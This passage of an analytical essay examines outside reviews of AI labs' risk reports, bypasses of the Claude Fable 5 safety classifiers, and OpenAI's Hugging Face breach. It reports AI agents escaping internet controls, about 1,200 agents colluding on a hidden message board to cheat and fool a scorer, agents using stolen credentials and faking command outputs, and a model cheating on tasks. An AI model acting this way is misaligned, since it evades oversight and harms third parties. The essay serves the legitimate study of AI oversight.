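| Anthropic's claim | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low |
| Unpublished material METR saw | Full report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Survey questions, some monitoring results, internal review |
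| Redactions | Short passages on training and internal research | Five passages | None submitted for comment |
| Anthropic's control over METR's text | Right to check for secrets; no changes | Right to check for secrets and to veto; one point reworded | Right to check for secrets and to veto; no changes |
| METR's verdict | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |

### Access, redactions and the veto

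METR's access led to at least one important correction. During the pilot, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had penalised the model in training for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. A model penalised for this might learn to hide such intentions instead of losing them. Anthropic first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

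METR could not check everything Anthropic told it, so its review depended heavily on the company's honesty, as an audit at one of the lower assurance levels does. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to catch any misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

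METR found the redactions in both sabotage reports reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage in the Opus 4.6 report with little downside. METR's judgement was useful to the public because only someone who has read the redacted text can tell whether it undermines the rest of the report. The February risk report had no marked redactions for METR to judge, but Anthropic only summarised the internal tests, monitoring and staff survey it had relied on. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of this evidence.

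METR sent all three reviews to Anthropic before publication under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of the two 2026 reviews, but it let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. METR reworded one minor point in the Opus 4.6 review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

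If outsiders know that a review is taking place, a developer's power to veto publication does not by itself make a favourable result less convincing, because the developer would have allowed that result to be published anyway. The danger is that an assessor softens its criticism to avoid a veto. Anthropic allowed the May review to be published, which is some evidence that METR did not soften its criticism much. METR says it wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information.

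### The staff survey

Opus 4.6 had scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer show what it could not do. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model could not automate research. Anthropic had already written in February that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

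The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. Three participants said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

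METR learned that one of the five had never directly given a new answer. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic had still counted a missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered the question. In the executive summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

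The answer options were a more basic problem. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%. Even if all 16 had ticked it without prompting, the survey could not have shown that they thought the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write any percentage.

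More respondents would not have solved this. If 1,600 people had ticked the "<50%" box, readers would have had a much better idea of how many employees held that view, but would still have known only that they put the danger below 50%. The sample of 16 was also small. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model could replace an entry-level colleague, a random sample of that size would have missed all of them about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶). METR rated the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one.

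The framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees at the start of the survey that it was a main input to deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a capability level at which the company's rules required stronger safeguards. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue and thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose, but employees could easily tell which answer the company expected.

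Anthropic followed up selectively, with five employees whose answers implied more risk. If several of them had misunderstood the question, some of the other 11 may have too, and correcting errors in only one direction makes a result more reassuring even if every correction is right. Checking surprising answers is good practice, and METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

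METR also doubted that employees could answer accurately, however carefully Anthropic asked. Its own experiments on software developers had made it sceptical of people's judgement about how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that they could judge the upper limit of a model's abilities after using it only briefly.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly. Anthropic had also concentrated on full automation, but METR pointed out that AI progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction.

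### Agreeing with a conclusion without endorsing the argument

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the risk report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been public for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR found this evidence useful but not sufficient.

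A reviewer can accept a developer's conclusion while rejecting the developer's argument for it. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that a model can automate dangerous research, or odds of 9:1 that it cannot. The developer's survey is weak evidence and only doubles the odds to 18:1, which leaves a 5.3% chance. Independent tests and months of public use then multiply the odds by 20, to 360:1, and the chance falls to about 0.3%. The reviewer now agrees that the chance is very low. But a reviewer who had seen only the survey would still put it at 5.3%, which few people would call very low when a catastrophe is at stake.

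The May review can therefore be accurately summarized as "METR agrees that the risk is very low", but it would be false to say that METR endorsed Anthropic's case.

Good evidence that the risk is low is largely enough to justify continuing to offer Opus 4.6, even if the evidence comes from somebody other than Anthropic. Anthropic could reuse a reliable method of ruling out a dangerous ability on later models, but METR's agreement about Opus 4.6 is no reason to trust the same survey when Anthropic gives it to staff about a stronger model. By the time METR published its review, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the risk report's claim nor its own review applied to it.

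The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report contains a milder version of the same split. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals that conflict with what the developer intended) from the company's tests. METR expected that the model could recognise artificial test scenarios, in which case good behaviour in them would show little about how it behaves elsewhere.

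METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, although its methods for detecting cheating in the two models were not identical. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than planning a catastrophe, but Anthropic had missed some minor misbehaviour in its assessment, so METR suspected that it had missed other things as well.

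### Verdicts that arrive after release

METR completed all three reviews after customers had started using the models. Anthropic (2025) based the pilot report largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, and METR published its review on 28 October. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when METR began reviewing the sabotage report on 11 February 2026. METR published that review in March and wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not been "publicly deployed for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

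Part of the evidence for METR's verdict came from the release of Opus 4.6, so nobody had it on launch day. The public carried whatever risk there was while that evidence accumulated. The verdict can support a decision to leave the model available, but it could not have supported the decision to release it, and citing it now to justify the release would be circular.

The value of a quiet period depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause a noticeable incident by then. If a safe model would cause none, then:

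likelihood ratio of a quiet period = 1 ÷ (1 − chance that a dangerous model would have caused a noticeable incident)

If that chance is 80%, a quiet period multiplies the odds of safety by five. If it is 5%, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.05. The chance is probably high for automated research, because many customers push a new model to do as much as it can and some would publicise a spectacular success. It is much lower for sabotage, because a model that had subtly poisoned its successor's training data might cause no visible harm for months or years. A few weeks without visible problems are therefore better evidence that a model lacks a conspicuous ability than that it lacks hidden goals.

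Some incidents also go unnoticed because nobody is looking for them. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic discovered only in a retrospective review that models in an evaluation had had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and had hacked real websites in three incidents. These failures occurred in testing rather than in customers' use of Opus 4.6, so they do not refute METR's verdict. But they are a reason to be careful about assuming that no incidents happened because none were reported.

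Earlier reviews are possible. METR gave Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 sabotage review in two weeks, and a draft of its automated-research review in about five and a half. Anthropic could have started the process that long before a launch, or released the model to a small group of customers first, which would have produced some evidence from real use while exposing fewer people. METR's *Featured Research* has an entry on a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched it. An outside assessor can therefore publish something on launch day, although testing a model's abilities may be quicker than reviewing a developer's whole argument.

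### What Anthropic said and changed

Anthropic described the pilot review fairly. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that METR and an internal review team "ultimately endorse our assessment of the level of risk", but that both had raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. The strong word "endorse" applied to the level of risk and not to the argument. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues largely agreed with the criticisms.

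They also said that the exercise had led them to substantially revise their account of how sabotage might happen, and had supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Some of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than half of the original ones.

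Anthropic also improved the Opus 4.6 sabotage report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. The significant objections were that Anthropic had considered too few ways training could produce a misaligned model, and that it had not clearly stated, in testable terms, which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

METR's main objections, to the tests for misalignment and the limited evidence about the model's abilities, remained after the revision. Anthropic also kept its statement that "0 of 16 participants" had believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher, although METR had said this somewhat overstated the survey's results.

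Alongside its May review, METR published an updated version. It had written the update in April, expecting Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and make clear that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the software around the model. In that version, METR rated Anthropic's presentation of the evidence as sufficient. For both 2026 reviews, METR recommends that readers use the original version, which assesses the report Anthropic first supplied. A developer deserves credit for fixing faults, but a reader who sees only the updated review may overestimate the quality of the developer's first attempt.

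### Anthropic's rules on external review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3 took effect in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has applied since 8 July. In it, the company says it wants external reviewers' judgements to "carry significant weight in the eyes of the public" and its employees, but describes external review as an experiment.

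An external review of a risk report is compulsory only if both of these conditions hold:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must have concluded either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

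GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". Opus 4.6 did not meet it, so Anthropic's submission of the February report to METR was voluntary. The second condition is easier to defend, since any expert can criticise a report that Anthropic publishes in full.

The first condition depends on Anthropic's own judgement of whether its models can automate research, and in May METR found the evidence for that judgement inadequate. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model lacks this ability, it will also conclude that its rules don't require an external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can get round this problem. Since 29 April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of any risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

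Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those doing the work must not have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic promises not to restrict what reviewers publish, except to protect confidential information. It would therefore have to give up the general veto it held over METR's 2026 reviews.

The rules still allow an external verdict to arrive after the deployment decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the risk report and make the final deployment decision. The report then goes to the board and the trust, and within a week of that to external reviewers, whom Anthropic asks to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the trust do theirs, and may require this later. For now, a reviewer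 who concludes that the risk is too high can embarrass the company but cannot stop a release.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, apparently without an external review. According to thezvi, the trust had not requested one and should at least do so next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found it less confident than before, because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests. The same problem had led Anthropic to rely on a survey of 16 employees in February.

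## Claude Fable 5: outside testing, a government order and its reversal

METR's favourable reviews of the Claude models arrived when customers were already using them. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gathered outside findings before the launch on 9 June 2026, mostly from people it had invited or paid to break the model's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a class of harmful requests, and Anthropic cited this as a reason to release the model to everyone. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch the model off. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

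### The case for release

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 differs in its classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone who could get past the cybersecurity classifiers at will could use much of Mythos 5's hacking ability.

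Anthropic said in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards had become "robust enough for a general release". It reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Specialist testers had not found one that worked on long tasks either, although Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had "made progress towards one" during brief testing.

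Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives more detail on the cybersecurity tests:

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Harmful answers to single questions, and some steps of longer attacks |
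| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | Jailbreaks for several tasks, including an attack on the Firefox browser |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known techniques | No harmful answers to single questions |

The 1,000 hours came from the public bounty, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8. That model had the same main classifier as Fable 5, but the detector that screens traffic before it has to be trained separately for each model. The total is also an estimate. Anthropic wrote that 100,000 attempts represented "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". That is an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick tries.

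Anthropic listed other limits in the card, including that participants could not automate their attacks through its programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and still completed only 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. That is good evidence of an improvement over the previous model.

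AISI's result was the least reassuring. Within a few hours, its team got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it to complete an attack, and were still working on this when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that these results were interim and that the time taken did not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compared with others.

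Whether AISI had already found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. Its first technique seems to have worked on questions in several areas of hacking, but not on long tasks. Anthropic reasonably cares most about long tasks, because they allow large-scale attacks. But a reader who saw only "no universal jailbreak" would not have guessed that experts could get harmful answers on the first day.

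Anthropic's aim was also more modest than the headline figure suggests. It expected the safeguards to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and AISI's test had barely lasted that long. Anthropic planned to catch successful attackers by monitoring use and keeping customers' data for 30 days.

People dropped qualifications as they repeated the claim. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on 12 June 2026, described "thousands of hours" of testing by the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff. That total may well be right, but Anthropic left out AISI's progress. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* then described the 1,000 hours as tests of Fable 5 itself by internal and external teams.

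### What 1,000 hours without a find can prove

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that they find none in T hours is:

P(no finds) = e^(−λT)

To get an upper limit on the rate, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = ln 20 ÷ T ≈ 3 ÷ T

With no finds in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper limit is about 3 per 1,000 hours. A higher rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. At the limit itself, 10,000 equally skilled hours would yield about 30 universal jailbreaks on average. (The same rule gave the 240 million miles without a death that Cruise would have needed.)

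The true rate could be far below the limit, or even zero. But attackers may need only one universal jailbreak, because whoever finds it can share it. What matters more is therefore the chance that they find at least one:

| True rate per 10,000 hours | Chance that 1,000 hours find none | Chance that 10,000 hours find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 63% |
| 10 | 37% | Over 99.9% |
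| 30 | 5% | Over 99.9% |

If the true rate were one per 10,000 hours, the bounty would have had a 90% chance of finding nothing, yet attackers who put in 10,000 hours would probably succeed. They could reach that total quickly, because Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a million of 100 million users spent 100 hours each on an attack, they would total 10,000 hours.

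A clean result is much better at ruling out very weak safeguards than at distinguishing between stronger ones. It is 20 times as likely at the lowest rate in the table as at the highest, but only 1.1 times as likely at 0.1 finds per 10,000 hours as at 1. Tripling the search to 3,000 hours would lower the upper limit to one find per 1,000 hours, which is still ten per 10,000 hours.

These figures assume a constant rate of success, but attackers learn as they go. AISI, for example, built its longer attacks on its first success. If a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours of sustained work, 100 people who each give up after ten hours will find nothing, while one team that works for three weeks may succeed, so the two groups of testers can't be compared by counting hours.

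The calculation also assumes that later attackers are as skilled as the testers and have similar tools. A criminal group that can automate its attempts may find more per hour than a bounty participant who can't. On the other hand, real attackers risk losing their accounts, and Anthropic can block a technique once it notices it. Some of the 30 possible finds might never be useful to anyone.

Finally, the hours have to be independent. If most participants tried the same tricks, their 1,000 hours might contain only 100 hours' worth of different ideas, and the upper limit would rise to 30 per 1,000 hours. These limits also apply to Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and they apply to Fable 5 only if the two setups are about equally hard to break.

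Anthropic could have narrowed the uncertainty by letting AISI finish testing. A few more weeks might have uncovered a universal jailbreak to fix, or made the failure to find one more convincing. The delay would have cost Anthropic revenue and kept a useful model from its customers, and no amount of testing could have proved that a universal jailbreak didn't exist. Anthropic never claimed such proof, and said at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible.

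### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards soon after the launch. Several news outlets reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had alerted the Trump administration, according to Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*.

The administration and Anthropic describe the next hours differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government had called at 1 p.m., given the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

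Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. and required the company to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

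What is known of the government's reasons comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters. Fortune (2026) reported that they believed the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities and were not swayed by Anthropic's reply that other available models could do the same. They felt that Amazon's findings gave them "proof" of a national security problem, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

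David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave a similar account under his own name. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration wanted to lift the restrictions once Anthropic fixed the flaw. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

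The dispute involved more than the bypass. Axios also reported that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. Anthropic's side said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat. The Pentagon had been in a separate legal fight with Anthropic since February. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export restrictions may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about the administration's motives.

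### How much the bypass showed

Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access to routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

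Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised on an international export-control agreement, reviewed the research after Anthropic gave her a copy. She said it showed the model doing what defenders need it to do, and called the restrictions "heavy handed". Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". They argued that other models had similar abilities and that Fable 5's safeguards were, if anything, too sensitive.

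These comparisons are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't already get, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could unlock. AISI's team had gone from single answers to parts of longer attacks in about two days, so officials had some reason to fear that a minor bypass could grow into a serious one. Testing this required trying the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 could do and weaker models could not. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but did not describe how hard anyone had tried to extend it.

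Both sides should also have expected a minor bypass. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there was a 10% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were dangerously weak. Suppose too that skilled researchers would find a minor bypass within three days 99% of the time if the safeguards were weak, and 90% of the time if they were strong. Finding one would then raise the chance of weak safeguards only from 10% to about 11%.

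An 11% chance of dangerously weak safeguards might justify taking the model offline for a few weeks, since a serious cyberattack could do far more harm than the delay. But the 10% chance before Amazon's report would have justified nearly the same thing. Anthropic raised a related objection in its 12 June statement, saying that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The government's case is much stronger if Amazon's full report contained signs of a broader weakness, or if Anthropic did refuse to investigate. Outsiders can't settle either point from anonymous accounts.

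### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's staff met government researchers, including some from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. The talks ended with the controls still in place, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

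The model with fewer safeguards came back first. Access to it was limited to a list of known organisations, which was itself a safeguard and avoided the need to check every user's nationality.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Reuters, as cited in TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, reported that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

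The fix alone is a weak explanation for the reversal. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, blocking it made the model hardly any safer. Officials said the technique exposed a deeper weakness, and if so, blocking it would leave that weakness in place. The officials may have learned something more general from the two weeks of testing and talks, but there is little public evidence on this beyond one sentence in Anthropic's account.

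Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment. Anthropic did not say how long the researchers had tested the safeguards, what they had tried, whether they had looked for a universal jailbreak, or which other models they had compared Fable 5 with. It is also unclear whether this was CAISI's formal finding or the opinion of a few staff.

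The claim would be surprising if it covered the safeguards in place on 12 June, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. It could still be true, since safeguards can be much stronger than those on any other model and still have a gap that worries officials.

Anthropic is more likely to have paraphrased CAISI's view generously than to have invented the endorsement, since CAISI could have contradicted it and the company was still working with the government to offer Mythos 5 to more organisations. Anthropic reported AISI's verdict better in the system card, where it printed the findings in AISI's own words, including the successful attacks and the warning about how to interpret the results. A similar paragraph from CAISI would let readers judge how much weight to give its agreement.

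Lifting the controls restored Anthropic's freedom to offer Fable 5 to foreigners without a licence, but it was not a finding that the model was safe. Anthropic had needed no federal approval to launch the model on 9 June. The licence requirement began on 12 June and ended on 30 June. Anyone who cites the reversal as evidence of low risk would also have to explain why the order wasn't equally good evidence of high risk.

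Anthropic has since changed how it describes jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a severity scale based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. When Anthropic released a successor in September, Fable 5.1, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The scale should help governments avoid treating every bypass as an emergency. But a jailbreak could work on many tasks and still fall short of "critical" because it was hard to find or use, so the new claim may be weaker than "no universal jailbreak".

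### What the executive order of 2 June allows

A week before the launch, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold.

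Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with the government to choose those partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

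Under this arrangement, a good test result is only evidence. It is not a licence, because the order does not require one, and it does not protect the developer from later action. The order also does not give the government power to stop a release because of a bad result. A developer that described its participation as government approval would be claiming permission it had not received.

Under the order Trump signed, nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" compulsory licensing or clearance before release. This is narrower than the ban on agency licensing that Defense One reported, and a later section leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The Commerce Department already had power over exports, so it could require a licence for Fable 5 ten days after the signing without relying on the order.

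Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar, told Understanding AI that the government's legal position was "facially plausible" and that export controls "really can create a de facto licensing regime". This makes the voluntary tests harder to refuse, because developers now know what the government can do after a launch. TechRadar noted that in late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

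Some supporters of government oversight also objected to how the administration had used its power. Warner called for a law with clear rules for testing and approving the most advanced models. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Under such a process, Lutnick would have had to state his reasons, and Anthropic would have known what it had to show to get the models back.

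The administration had not published the voluntary framework by 9 September, more than five weeks after it was due. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump that day asking him to release it. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the public to know the standards and procedures for reviewing a model. Until those are public, a developer can announce that its model has been through federal review without customers knowing what the reviewers looked for or what would have counted as a failure.

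## OpenAI's outside assessors after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model host Hugging Face. Largely because of that breach, much more is public about the terms on which outsiders examine OpenAI than about the US government's reviews. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour, and on 16 November it announced longer assessments by four organisations. The same day, California sued the company over the breach.

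The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit flaws in programs to obtain secret codes called flags. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were running with reduced safeguards and got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises how it happened. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on an internal server. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the flags, but believed an automatic scorer would fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to trick it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked. An unreleased research model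 was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

### The August investigation

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigated the breach with two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. According to their full report (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to review more data and run more experiments. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. They took no payment.

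Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI supplied the computing, which METR valued at about $400,000, according to a reader who quoted the report on its discussion page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

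Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem.

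That bias weakens one of the more comforting findings, that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. If the AI analysts recognised a third of the deceptive transcripts, the true number would be three times their count. The finding that more than 7% of transcripts contained deliberately faked command outputs is more reliable, because missed cases would only raise the figure.

The investigators also could not query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the model under different conditions to find out what had caused its behaviour.

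OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on a narrow question: how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in connection with the attack. Virtually all the data came from 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt lists what they did not assess:

- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were
- how far the security compromise extended
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate

OpenAI had disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators examined neither issue. They also did not check the claims in OpenAI's report on the breach, or see the report before it came out.

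In July, METR had called for broader investigations into what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The August investigators could look for motives in the agents' reasoning, but their remit did not include tracing them back through training.

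One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, since OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That largely answers the worry about redactions, but not the one about future access. The limits on scope probably mattered more than either, because the investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards and so had no findings about them for OpenAI to redact.

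OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately described the assessors' work as an assessment of "the model behavior observed during the incident". Someone who remembers only that OpenAI brought in outside assessors could easily assume they also examined its safeguards.

### The November agreements

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In October, METR described what such access might involve, proposing that outsiders experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones.

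The four agreements OpenAI announced in November are narrower. Two of the assessors are new to this story: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give further terms.

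| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
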